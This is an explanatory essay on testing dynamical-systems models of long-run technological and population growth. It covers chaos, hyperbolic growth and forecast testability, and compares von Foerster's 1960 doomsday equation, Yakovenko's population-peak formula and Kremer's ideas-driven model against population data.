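# Testable predictions from dynamical-systems models of long-run technological growth

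## Dynamical systems, chaos and what makes a forecast testable

Models of long-run technological growth describe how population, economic output or technical knowledge rises over centuries and millennia. Many of them are dynamical systems, which are sets of quantities with a rule that determines how they change from their present values. Since 1960, cyberneticists, economists and computer scientists have written rules in which a quantity feeds back on its own growth. For example, more people have more ideas, and those ideas support more people. Researchers use these equations to calculate future values, and some of the resulting forecasts include a date.

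The first famous singularity date came from the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues. In 1960 they extended a curve through two thousand years of population figures, and it reached an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, thinks they meant it tongue in cheek. Mathematicians call the date at which the solution of a growth equation becomes infinite a finite-time singularity, which is a property of the equation and not an event in the world. Futurists borrowed the word for a looser idea, the singularity scenario, which is a forecast that technological or economic growth will accelerate without precedent around some date.

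Hardly anyone who works with these equations expects the infinity to occur. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) treats it as physicists treat singularities in their models, as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before the predicted date. Observers can instead check the predicted path leading up to that date.

### States, parameters, attractors and bifurcations

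A swinging pendulum is a simple example of a dynamical system. Its state is the position and velocity of the bob, which a forecaster needs to predict how the motion will continue. Its parameters are the numbers in the rule governing the motion that stay fixed while the state changes, such as the length of the rod and the friction at the pivot. "Deterministic" here means only that the parameters and the state at one moment allow just one future.

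Friction eventually brings a pendulum to rest, however hard the first push. The resting state is an attractor, a state or set of states on which paths from many starting points converge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) distinguishes four kinds. The pendulum at rest is a fixed point, and the hand of a clock follows a periodic loop. The tides are quasi-periodic because they follow a regular pattern without a fixed period. On an aperiodic attractor, the motion follows an intricate pattern but never seems to repeat. Chaos is motion of this kind. A quantity that grows without limit has no attractor.

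A bifurcation is a change in the kind of behaviour a system shows when a parameter passes a critical value. The standard example comes from ecology. May (1976), in *Simple mathematical models with very complicated dynamics*, considered insects that breed once a year and die before their offspring hatch. Let x be the size of this year's population, on a scale where 1 means such crowding that nothing survives to the next year. Next year's population is then

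m x (1 − x),

where m sets how fast the insects multiply when they are scarce. This rule is the logistic map. At m = 2.8 the population settles at 0.64 and stays there. At m = 3.2 it ends up alternating between 0.51 and 0.80, a crowded year after a sparse one, for ever. The critical value is 3. Beyond it come further bifurcations, each of which doubles the length of the cycle, and from about 3.57 the map can behave chaotically.

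An ecologist with long and accurate records of a population at m = 2.8 would see only a steady number. Unless she also knew the rule, she could not tell from those records that a modest rise in m would make the population alternate. Anyone who extrapolates from a curve assumes, usually without saying so, that the system will not cross a critical value.

### The growth equation

Most of the feedback models reduce, at least approximately, to a single equation:

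dy/dt = s y^(1+B).

Here y is the level of a growing quantity, such as population or gross world product (the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services produced in the world in a year). Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s y^B, where the constant s scales the growth rate and B is the feedback exponent. If B is 0, the growth rate is the same at every level and growth is exponential. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises with y and growth is hyperbolic.

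The solution is short enough that the Mathematical Association of America sets it as a student exercise. Collect the terms in y on one side, to get y^(−1−B) dy = s dt, and integrate from a starting level y0 at time 0. The result is y0^(−B) − y^(−B) = B s t, which rearranges to

y = 1 / (B s (T − t))^(1/B), where T = 1 / (B s y0^B).

As t approaches T, the denominator goes to zero and y becomes infinite. Since s y0^B is the initial growth rate, the time left until the singularity is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. For an economy growing at 2 per cent a year, the equation predicts a singularity in 50 years if B is 1 and in 100 years if B is 0.5.

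Doubling times show the same thing without calculus. With B = 1, each doubling of y also doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, then 12.5, and the infinite series sums to 200 years. In general, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. Starting from the same 100-year doubling, the singularity is 341 years away if B = 0.5 and almost 1,500 years away if B = 0.1. A forecaster who is sure of the feedback but unsure of its strength can therefore say very little about the date.

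Growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity, as Ord shows with the equation dy/dt = y log y. The growth rate here is log y, so each doubling of y adds a fixed amount to it. Successive doublings therefore take times roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A singularity requires the doubling times to add up to a finite total, as they would if they shrank in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. Here their sum has no limit, so y stays finite at every date. The result is doubly exponential growth, in which log y itself grows exponentially.

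Subtracting a crowding term from exponential growth gives dy/dt = k y − k y²/K. The solution is the logistic curve, which begins almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling K. Many processes that looked exponential turned out to be the lower part of such a curve.

The table compares the four curves, with constants chosen so that each doubles in its first hundred years. The numbers are multiples of the starting level. The logistic curve's ceiling is ten times its starting level, and the doubly exponential curve starts from y = 10.

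| Growth law | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 200 | Year 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.43 | 2 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Exponential | 1.41 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Doubly exponential | 1.38 | 2 | 4.9 | 73 |
| Hyperbolic (B = 1) | 1.33 | 2 | infinite | none |

At year 50 the highest and lowest figures differ by about 7 per cent, much less than the uncertainty in estimates of world population before modern censuses. An analyst with only the first century of such data could fit any of the four curves well and would have no good reason to prefer one, even though the curves diverge later.

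### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Even if the equation is right, the starting value may be measured wrongly, and the effect of that error on the forecast depends on the equation. Under exponential growth, a starting value 1 per cent too high gives a forecast 1 per cent too high at every later date. Under hyperbolic growth with B = 1 and a true singularity 200 years off, the same error makes the predicted singularity two years too early. The forecast level is then 4 per cent too high in year 150, 25 per cent too high in year 190, and infinite in year 198, when the true level is still finite. A small measurement error therefore has little effect on the predicted date of the singularity but a large effect on the forecast level just before it.

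Chaos is behaviour of a deterministic system in which tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially while the motion stays bounded. The logistic map at m = 4 is an example simple enough to work out by hand. Two runs that start at 0.3 and 0.300001 reach 0.0434 and 0.0430 after ten steps. After twenty steps they are at 0.94 and 0.03, as unrelated as two numbers drawn at random.

If x is the squared sine of an angle, then 4x(1 − x) is the squared sine of twice that angle, so each step of the map x → 4x(1 − x) doubles the angle and any error in it. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million, so an error of one in a million grows to fill the whole range. Measuring a thousand times more accurately postpones the failure by only about ten steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

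The Lyapunov exponent puts a number on this. It is the average exponential rate at which a very small error grows, and for a map it is the long-run average of the logarithm of the slope, taken at each point the system visits. For the logistic map at m = 4 it equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 per step. The prediction horizon is the time after which an initial measurement error has grown as large as the quantity being forecast. It is roughly

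ln(size of the quantity / size of the error) / Lyapunov exponent.

Because the error enters only through its logarithm, each further step of warning costs a doubling of accuracy.

Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, warns that the Lyapunov exponent is an average over infinite time, and that over shorter periods errors can grow at any rate or even shrink. In the logistic map at m = 4, they shrink whenever x lies between 0.375 and 0.625, which happens on about 16 per cent of steps. A forecast that starts when errors are shrinking or growing slowly can therefore stay accurate for longer than a formula based on the exponent would suggest.

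The meteorologist Edward Lorenz brought the phenomenon to wide notice. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) numerically solved three equations for the circulation of a fluid between a warm lower surface and a cool upper one. The flow oscillated with slowly growing swings for some 1,650 steps, then began to reverse direction at irregular intervals without ever settling down. Lorenz concluded that no method could predict the sufficiently distant weather unless observers knew present conditions exactly. He could not say whether "sufficiently distant" meant a few days or a few centuries. Later in the 1960s, meteorologists put the limit at about two weeks, an estimate that Encyclopedia.pub traces to an error-doubling time of five days in more realistic models.

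Much remains predictable beyond the horizon. May gives the long-run density of the logistic map at m = 4 as proportional to 1 divided by the square root of x(1 − x), so the values pile up near the two ends. This density implies that x averages 0.5, stays between 0 and 1, and spends about a fifth of its time above 0.9. We can't predict whether step 1,000 will be above 0.9, but roughly 205 of a thousand steps should be. The effect of changing m is also predictable. The largest value the map can produce is m/4, so cutting m from 4 to 3.8 caps x at 0.95. Cutting m to 3.2 replaces chaos with the two-year alternation.

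Werndl argues that what is new about chaos is that sufficiently old measurements make practically no difference to the probability of any event being predicted. That leaves the forecaster with only the long-run distribution. Weather services already do something somewhat similar when they run a model from many slightly different starting points and report the share of runs in which it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea that chaotic systems are unpredictable a myth, which is fair if "predict" includes forecasting probabilities over a limited time.

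Chaos matters less for growth models than popular writing about it suggests. May notes that in continuous time, it seems to take at least three interacting variables to produce chaos. The equation dy/dt = s y^(1+B) has only one, and its solution always rises. If a forecast from it fails, the cause is wrong parameters or a wrong equation, not the butterfly effect. Chaos can arise in models with several variables, or in models that advance in jumps from one generation to the next.

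### Conditions for a testable forecast

A forecast is testable if some possible observation would count against it. With growth models this is easy to evade. A forecaster who may decide afterwards what to measure, which data to fit and when the model stopped applying can rescue almost any equation. Five commitments close off those exits, provided that the forecaster makes them before the outcome is known:

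- a measurable variable, named in advance
- parameters fixed before the test begins
- an error band around the predicted value
- a stated range of validity
- a rival or null model that predicts something else

A null model is a simpler account, often of chance alone, that a theory must beat before its fit counts as evidence.

Suppose, using the table of growth laws, that an observer in year 100 expects hyperbolic growth with B = 1. She forecasts that gross world product in year 150 will be 4 times its starting level, give or take 10 per cent, and claims the law is valid up to 10 times the starting level. Her rival expects plain exponential growth and forecasts 2.8 times. A measurement of 4.1 would strongly support her forecast, and one of 2.9 would refute it. In year 125, the two forecasts would be 2.7 and 2.4, too close to separate with that error band. Distinguishing a feedback model from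 its rivals therefore takes time or very good data, because their forecasts must differ by more than the noise.

The choice of variable matters because "technology" has no unit. Ord points out that recent models of AI research often track the computational efficiency of AI systems because nobody has a satisfactory measure of the systems' intelligence. This makes the forecasts checkable, but a successful forecast would confirm only a claim about efficiency, not one about intelligence.

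The parameters must stay fixed for the forecast to be testable. An analyst who re-estimates s and B with each decade's new figures will always have a curve that fits the past and a singularity date in the future. Refitting is a reasonable way to keep a model up to date, but it doesn't test the model, because the predicted date moves whenever new data would contradict it.

Models are hardest to judge fairly when they hold for only part of the path. Ord defends such models, arguing that hyperbolic growth may describe a process well across many orders of magnitude, fail near some upper limit, and still be a successful model if it predicted that stretch better than equally simple alternatives. This seems right, and physical systems support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes motor-driven pendulums that behave chaotically, as their equations predict, until the parts warm up,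 the friction and driving frequency drift, and the chaos disappears. This change doesn't discredit the equations. But the defence works only if the forecaster set the limits beforehand. "The model broke down before the singularity" is true of every finite outcome, so it can't be used on its own to distinguish a good model from a bad one.

Nonlinear models need rivals more than other models do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, better data or added detail will bring a roughly correct linear model's output closer to the real system, but even a refinement in the right direction can make a nonlinear model's output worse. Modellers commonly assume that both kinds of model will improve. Several different nonlinear models may also fit the same observations, so a close fit shows only that a model is one of the candidates, and choosing between them requires a case where their predictions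 differ.

Waiting fifty years for such a case is impractical, so researchers often use a hindcast, a forecast made with only the data available at some past date and scored against what followed. Roodman's procedure, designed for models that include random shocks, fits the model to the data up to a chosen year, simulates many possible continuations to the next data point, and records the percentile at which the real value falls among them. It then repeats these steps for later years. If the model is right, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 and be independent of one another. A run of percentiles near the top means that the real values were repeatedly higher than most of the simulated ones, and a run near the bottom means that they were repeatedly lower. A hindcast is still weaker evidence than a true forecast, because the modeller already knows what happened, and that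 knowledge can influence the choice of equation even when the later data are left out of the fit.

### Popper's argument against predicting history

The philosopher Karl Popper held that no such precautions could make the course of history predictable. He aimed his argument at historicism, his name for the belief that social science can discover laws of historical development and foretell the next stages. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he announced a refutation on "strictly logical" grounds, whose outline the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces:

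1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Builders of growth models can hardly dispute the first premise, since they start by assuming it. The argument for the second is that anyone who could state today what science will discover in 2050 would already have made the discovery. Popper extended this to machines, arguing that no predictor, human or mechanical, can predict its own future results by scientific means.

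The argument's conclusion depends on the word "strongly" in the opening premise. An essay in Mises Wire omits the word, and the conclusion then doesn't follow, because an outcome can be influenced by something unpredictable and still be mostly predictable. Popper accepted that economists can test a theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He ruled out predicting history only so far as new knowledge shapes it.

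That exception covers almost everything of interest in models of technological growth, so defending them requires a more direct reply to Popper. A model can predict the rate of technological growth without predicting particular discoveries, just as an insurer can forecast how many policyholders will die next year without knowing which ones. The growth equation describes only how fast the combined effect of inventions accumulates. Popper's logical point concerns the content of future knowledge, which the equation does not predict.

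However, an insurer's tables work because one death barely affects the chances of the next, and discoveries are not independent in this way. The scientific method changed the rate at which later discoveries arrived, and modern contraception weakened the link between prosperity and births on which the population models rely. Predicting rates without predicting the discoveries themselves is legitimate only if the rates do not depend much on which discoveries are made. In terms of the equation, s and B must stay constant while knowledge grows. Whether they do is an empirical question, and any test of these models is in large part a test of whether they do.

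Popper would have treated this as a question about the difference between what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* calls "immutable laws and contingent trends". A law holds wherever its conditions are met, while a trend describes one stretch of history and lasts only as long as the circumstances behind it. Human history has happened only once, and Popper compared the historicist to someone who has carefully studied a single caterpillar and still cannot foresee the butterfly. Farnam Street applies the point to technology, arguing that confirmations of humanity's movement towards greater technological complexity are easy to collect, but that no number of them makes the movement a law.

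Popper objected that historicists project trends while forgetting the conditions those trends depend on. He did not deny that trends exist or that science can explain them. His example of a trend was population growth, which, he wrote, might persist for thousands of years and then change within a decade.

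## The 1960 population equation that predicted 13 November 2026

Three years after Popper's book came out, three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois took the trend he had used as his example, population growth, and extrapolated it to infinity. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) put the singularity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive, so anyone can now check the whole forecast.

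### Why people might differ from fruit flies

The paper begins with an imaginary population that has unlimited food and faces no hazards. Its birth and death rates per head stay constant, so the difference between them, which the paper calls productivity, is also constant and the population grows exponentially. For real animals, biologists usually assume that productivity falls as numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. That assumption leads to the logistic curve, which fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well.

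Von Foerster and his co-authors suspected that humans were an exception. Animals that can't communicate well compete, and one's gain is nearly always another's loss, but people can talk and form coalitions. In the extreme case, the whole population acts as one player in a two-person game against nature, and a bigger coalition plays the game better. It shields its members from more hazards and gives them better living conditions than the wild would. Productivity would then rise with population size. Von Foerster's group pointed to the steady build-up of social organisation through history, the growth of cities in recent centuries and the spread of mass communication in recent decades.

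This is a thin basis for a law of history, and the paper offers it only tentatively. Nobody measured communication, and the equation has no term for it. Economists later supplied a fuller mechanism, in which more people have more ideas. The 1960 paper simply assumes that the growth rate is proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is a constant to be found from the data. This is the growth equation with feedback exponent B = 1/k, and its solution is

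N = K / (t0 − t)^k.

Here t is the year, K sets the scale, and t0 is the date of the singularity, which the authors named "doomsday".

### Twenty-four estimates and a birthday

A search of the literature gave 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The authors used world totals so that migration and local ups and downs would largely cancel out, and they discarded estimates that seemed to copy one another. They then found the three constants by least squares, a method that picks the values that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data:

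- t0 = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years
- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009
- K = 179 billion, plus or minus 14 billion

Estimates typically differed from the curve by 7 per cent. A k of 0.990 makes B about 1.01, so the curve is almost exactly the hyperbolic case with B = 1, in which each doubling takes half the remaining time. On this curve, the next doubling would take 34 years from 1960, five and a half years from the start of 2016, and about five months from the start of 2026.

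The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The equation gave a date 0.87 of the way through 2026, which is roughly that day. Interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed to the error bound in the small print. It was five and a half years either way, which gives a range from May 2021 to May 2032.

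The authors also wrote that Charlemagne, using the evidence available in his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about ten years. The paper doesn't show the calculations, and it measures accuracy against the date that the authors had fitted themselves. These hindcasts show that the fitted date became more stable as data accumulated, but they couldn't show that it was right.

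They also reassured readers that they had to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond the last observation. That figure comes from counting years from the birth of Christ, an arbitrary starting point for a population. The curve had doubled fewer than five times between year 0 and 1958, and the forecast required it to double infinitely many times in the next 69 years.

For amusement, the authors also extended the curve back in time. It gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, although astronomers then put the age of the universe at no more than 24 billion years. The authors explained that the assumption of communication loses its meaning that far back. They therefore accepted a limit on the equation's validity in the distant past, but they did not give one for the coming decades.

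### The equation's record

The table compares the equation's values for the start of each year with United Nations estimates for the middle. This difference in timing matters only near the end.

| Year | Equation (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Equation's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −7% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | −12% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −6% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | +12% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | +55% |
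| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | +237% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | about 12 times too high |

The equation underestimated the world's population for the first three decades. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) says the world reached 4 billion people in 1974, but the equation didn't reach that figure until 1980. It had caught up by 1994, when *Population Question Revisited* (Moffett, 1994) put the population at about 5.6 billion, matching the equation's value for the start of that year.

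Accounts of the crossover differ slightly. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter around 1993, halfway to doomsday. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms puts the real population still ahead of schedule at the halfway point. The two curves were so close by then that a small revision of the population estimates can change which was higher.

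After the crossover, the equation quickly failed. If we allow an error of 14 per cent, twice the typical gap in the original fit, its predictions hold until about 2001. After that, the error exceeds the limit and grows every year.

The equation's growth rate went wrong much earlier than its population figure. The usual verdict that it was right until the 1990s, which Shendruk (2026) also gives in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, is therefore too kind, because a rising growth rate is what distinguishes a hyperbolic model. The equation predicted that world population would grow by 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 2 per cent in 1977, 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. Actual growth averaged about 2 per cent a year from 1960 to 1974, 1.8 per cent from then until 1990, and 1.2 per cent between 2000 and 2022. Shendruk notes that the growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just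 as the paper came out.

The close match in the early 1990s was therefore a coincidence. The equation's population estimates started too low and grew too slowly, then grew too fast and overtook the actual population. An analyst who tested growth rates could have rejected the equation by 1990, when its population estimate was still only 6 per cent off.

The population also took longer to double than the equation predicted. Hart gives 1926 for two billion people, 1974 for four billion and 2022 for eight billion, so each doubling took 48 years. With B close to 1, the second should have taken about 24 years and ended in 1998. Growth over those 96 years was only exponential on average, and the growth rate was falling by the end.

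### Projection or forecast?

The paper caused an "immediate stir", according to Newkey-Burden's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). *Science* printed two batches of letters about it in 1961, and von Foerster, Mora and Amiot replied there in April 1962 with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists these exchanges and two later ones in his bibliography, *Papers on World Population*. James Serrin asked in *Science* in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Umpleby in effect answered in 1987 with "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

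Umpleby's title was correct that the population was ahead of schedule. The equation gives 4.7 billion for 1987, and the real population was about 5 billion. But this lead was also an error in the equation's prediction, and it was already shrinking. Readers who took it as a sign that doomsday was coming early were looking at the size of the population, although its growth rate had already begun to fall.

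The 1962 title's distinction between projections and forecasts matters more for testing. A projection is a calculation of what would follow if certain rates or rules continued to hold, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. A projection can contain an arithmetical mistake, but later events cannot refute it. The 1960 paper contains both. Its subtitle makes the infinite population conditional on the growth pattern of the previous two thousand years continuing, which is a projection. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* listed further conditions, among them that humanity avoids nuclear war and develops an unlimited food supply. But the paper's text also includes a forecast: "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years".

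The same disagreement returned in 2026, when Javier Birchenall reassessed the paper in *Science* under the title "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, credits him with recovering the model's originality and reporting both its early successes and its eventual failure, but objects that he misses the humour. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, and recalls that it was meant partly to show how hopeless a model with unchanging rules is, and partly to press people to act on population growth before finite resources limited it. On this reading, von Foerster expected the extrapolation to fail because complex systems adapt and regulate themselves.

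Rocha is probably right about what von Foerster believed, and MacEachern also doubts that the authors really expected humanity to end that day. But the equation gave definite numbers for every year, and their accuracy can be judged regardless of what the authors thought of the last one. The equation's failure also can't count as a successful prediction of self-regulation. The paper gave no indication of when regulation would begin or how strong it would be, so a slowdown in 1970 or in 2020 would have fit the idea equally well.

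### The missing variable

The demographic transition stopped the acceleration. This is the shift from high to low death and birth rates that societies go through as they grow richer and healthier. Death rates fall first, because of better food, sanitation and medicine. Birth rates stay high for some decades, so the population grows fast. Then families have fewer children, and growth slows, stops or turns into decline.

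The 1960 equation can't distinguish a fall in deaths from a rise in births, because it combines both in one number, productivity, which it treats as depending only on population size. The difference matters for later growth because death rates can only fall so far, and the conditions that lower them tend, after a delay, to lower birth rates too.

The transition explains both of the equation's errors. In the 1950s and 1960s, death rates were falling rapidly in much of the world while birth rates remained high. This pushed growth above the curve and put the world "ahead of schedule". Birth rates then fell, which pulled growth below the curve. Hart reports that in 1960 there were 32 births a year for every 1,000 people and women had five children on average. The figures are now 16 births and 2.2 children. An equation in which the growth rate always rises with population cannot produce this rise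 and subsequent fall in the growth rate, whatever its constants.

Cohen complained to Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation, but the paper's last section discusses that possibility. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. Since nobody wanted to shorten lives, the mechanism would have to control births. The authors calculated that the birth rate had to fall to about half its 1960 value, with an average family of just over two children. They mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families, and thought any such control would be extraordinarily difficult to set up.

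The birth rate did fall by half, and the average family is now close to the size they named, though no worldwide authority arranged it. Some governments pushed hard for smaller families, but births also fell where governments did not. The authors had treated the fall as a policy for someone to impose, but it was largely a response by millions of households to changed circumstances, and it belonged inside the model. Lower birth rates haven't yet stopped population growth, because people live longer than they did in 1960 and the large generations born since then have been having children of their own.

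DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, observes that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births. He also credits the 1960 authors with correctly predicting, against the pessimists of their day, that technology would keep most of the growing population fed.

### How poorly the data fix the date

Even while growth was accelerating, the population data could not determine when the curve would become infinite. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette showed this, perhaps without intending to, in a 2001 paper that Yakovenko (2025) discusses in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. Using population data up to 2000, they fixed the singularity date in advance at 2030, 2040 and 2050, rather than estimating it from the data, and looked for the value of k that gave the best fit for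 each date.

| Singularity date fixed at | Best value of k | Implied feedback exponent B | Implied growth rate in 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.88 | 1.14 | 1.10% |
| 2040 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.12% |
| 2050 | 1.14 | 0.88 | 1.14% |

A later singularity date flattens the curve, but a larger exponent k can offset this by steepening it. The last column is calculated from the equation's growth rate, which is k divided by the time left before the singularity. The three curves have singularities 20 years apart, but their growth rates for 1950 differ by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, far less than anyone could detect in the population estimates of the time.

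Von Foerster's error of 5.5 years looks too small beside this. A least-squares error describes how far the date could move if the equation were exactly right and the scatter in the data were random. It doesn't account for the chance that the equation holds only approximately, or only for some centuries.

Yakovenko instead concludes from the three fits that the data are consistent with the simplest hyperbola, k = 1, because 0.88 and 1.14 lie within about 14 per cent of 1. That seems reasonable as a description of the past, but much of the precision in the predicted date comes from choosing k = 1.

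### A population peak in 2030

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that von Foerster's hyperbola fits a much shorter stretch of history than its authors thought. The population followed a slower curve until about 1700, and from 1700 to 2000 it followed a hyperbola with a singularity in 2030. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale burning of fossil fuels.

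He plots 1/N, the inverse of the population, against time. If k = 1, the points fall on a straight line that slopes down to zero at the singularity. The points from 1800 to 2000 lie close to such a line. After 2000 they curve above it, as they must, because 1/N can reach zero only if the population is infinite.

To describe the bend, he borrowed a formula that physicists use for curves that approach a crossing and then turn aside:

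N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²), with C = 263 billion.

Far from 2030, the 32 hardly matters, and the formula is nearly von Foerster's hyperbola. Close to 2030, the 32 keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so the population peaks at C/32, or about 8.23 billion, instead of becoming infinite. Afterwards the population falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062, about what the formula gives for 1998.

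The fitted curve stays close to the population data from 1700 to 2023, but its 2030 peak depends heavily on the choice of formula, which places the maximum at the hyperbola's singularity date by construction. Rounding off the same hyperbola differently changes the forecast. In 1996, the physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed that the speed of growth would peak at the singularity date, after which the population would level off and never decline. Yakovenko rejects that version because Kapitza's dates for the fastest growth, first 2007 and then 2000, don't agree with a hyperbola whose singularity is in 2030. This is a fair objection to Kapitza's curve, but many other curves remain possible.

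Yakovenko's physical reason for expecting a turn is that the characteristic time of growth, 1 divided by the growth rate, can't shrink much below a human lifespan. In his formula it never falls below 64 years, so growth peaks at about 1.6 per cent a year in 1998. But the world's population grew at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, a characteristic time of 50 years, and its growth rate peaked then, three decades earlier than in the formula. As with the 1960 equation, a curve can track the population closely and still be badly wrong about the growth rate, which matters most for predicting a peak.

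The data so far do not favour a 2030 peak. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the UN's figures as 8.23 billion for 2025 and 8.30 billion for July 2026, which would mean the world has already passed the predicted maximum. Yakovenko fitted World Bank data, which run slightly lower. They stood at 8.06 billion in 2023, and if they have since grown at about the UN's rate, they too are now a little above 8.23 billion. The growth rate is a bigger problem for the formula than a population excess of 1 per cent or less. The formula implies growth of about 0.4 per cent for 2026, while the UN projects 0.83 per cent.

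The UN expects a much later peak. Its 2024 revision projects that the population will reach about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly, according to Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024). *Global population growth is slowing* (Buchholz, 2026) still gave 2084 in July 2026. The UN builds its figures from births and deaths, so it has the variable that the hyperbolic models lack, but it must guess how fertility will change. According to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*, the UN now puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from 30 per cent a decade earlier.

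The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect fertility to fall faster than the UN does. They forecast that world population will peak at 9.0 billion in 2056, as the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 reported in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026). They found fertility still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign in any of them that the decline was levelling off.

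These forecasts will soon be easy to tell apart. The UN expects more than 9 billion people by 2037, which implies roughly 8.55 billion in 2030, about 4 per cent above Yakovenko's maximum. For 2040, his formula gives about 7.85 billion, while the other two forecasts show the population still rising. The prediction of a 2030 peak will have failed if the World Bank's count is still rising by tens of millions a year in the early 2030s.

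Yakovenko writes that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history and would not alter his main findings. That may be true of his finding that hyperbolic growth has ended, which hardly anyone disputes, but a delay that long would make his date wrong. A peak in 2050 would be much closer to the forecast that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick reached by studying births than to his own. His page *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* records that he was still lecturing on an "imminent peak" in 2026. The first clear test of that prediction should come within about five years.

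## Kremer's model: more people, more ideas, faster growth

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave the 1960 equation a firmer basis by combining two older ideas. Thomas Malthus had argued that population grows until it presses against the available food. Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon had argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. Together these ideas lead to almost exactly the same equation for world population, and they also predict how peoples who lost contact with one another for some ten thousand years should differ when they met again.

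### The derivation

Output Y depends on technology A, population N and land X:

Y = A N^a X^(1−a).

The constant a lies between 0 and 1, so twice as many people on the same land produce less than twice as much. The amount of land doesn't change, so we can set X to 1. Dividing by N then gives income per person:

y = A / N^(1−a).

Better technology raises income and crowding lowers it. Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows when income is above a level c and shrinks when income is below it. Economists call c subsistence income, but it is only the income at which births balance deaths, and it need not be close to starvation. In the simplest version, population adjusts at once, so income always equals c. Solving for N gives

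N = (A / c)^(1/(1−a)).

Technology alone now determines population. If a is 2/3, the exponent is 3. A technology that doubles what a given workforce can produce then supports eight times as many people, each no richer than before. In terms of growth rates,

growth rate of N = (growth rate of A) / (1 − a).

The last step concerns invention. Everyone has the same chance of having a useful idea, however many other people there are, and each idea improves technology by the same percentage on average. If g is research productivity per person, then

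growth rate of A = g N,

and therefore

growth rate of N = g N / (1 − a).

This is the growth equation with B = 1.

The assumption that each idea adds a fixed percentage is strong, because it means inventors build on everything already known without finding the next step any harder. Kremer also analyzes the case where each idea adds only a fixed amount. The population growth rate is then proportional to N^a, so B falls from 1 to about 2/3 and growth is still hyperbolic.

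A different change to the equations removes the singularity. Kremer adapted his model from one by the demographer Ronald Lee, which had the same two feedbacks in another mathematical form: people produce ideas, and ideas support people. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that the solutions of Lee's model are doubly exponential. Assuming both feedbacks is therefore not enough to imply a singularity.

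### Why it matters that ideas can be shared

Economists call crop rotation a nonrival good because a farmer who learns it takes nothing from the neighbours who already use it, unlike a family that eats a sack of grain. Inventing crop rotation takes the same effort whether a thousand people or a million will use it.

In Kremer's model, a larger population raises the growth rate because everyone can use the same idea. If the population doubles, there are twice as many inventors, and each invention still improves everyone's work. If people used up ideas as they use up grain, each invention would help only half as large a share of the population as before. That would cancel out the effect of having twice as many inventors, and population would grow exponentially.

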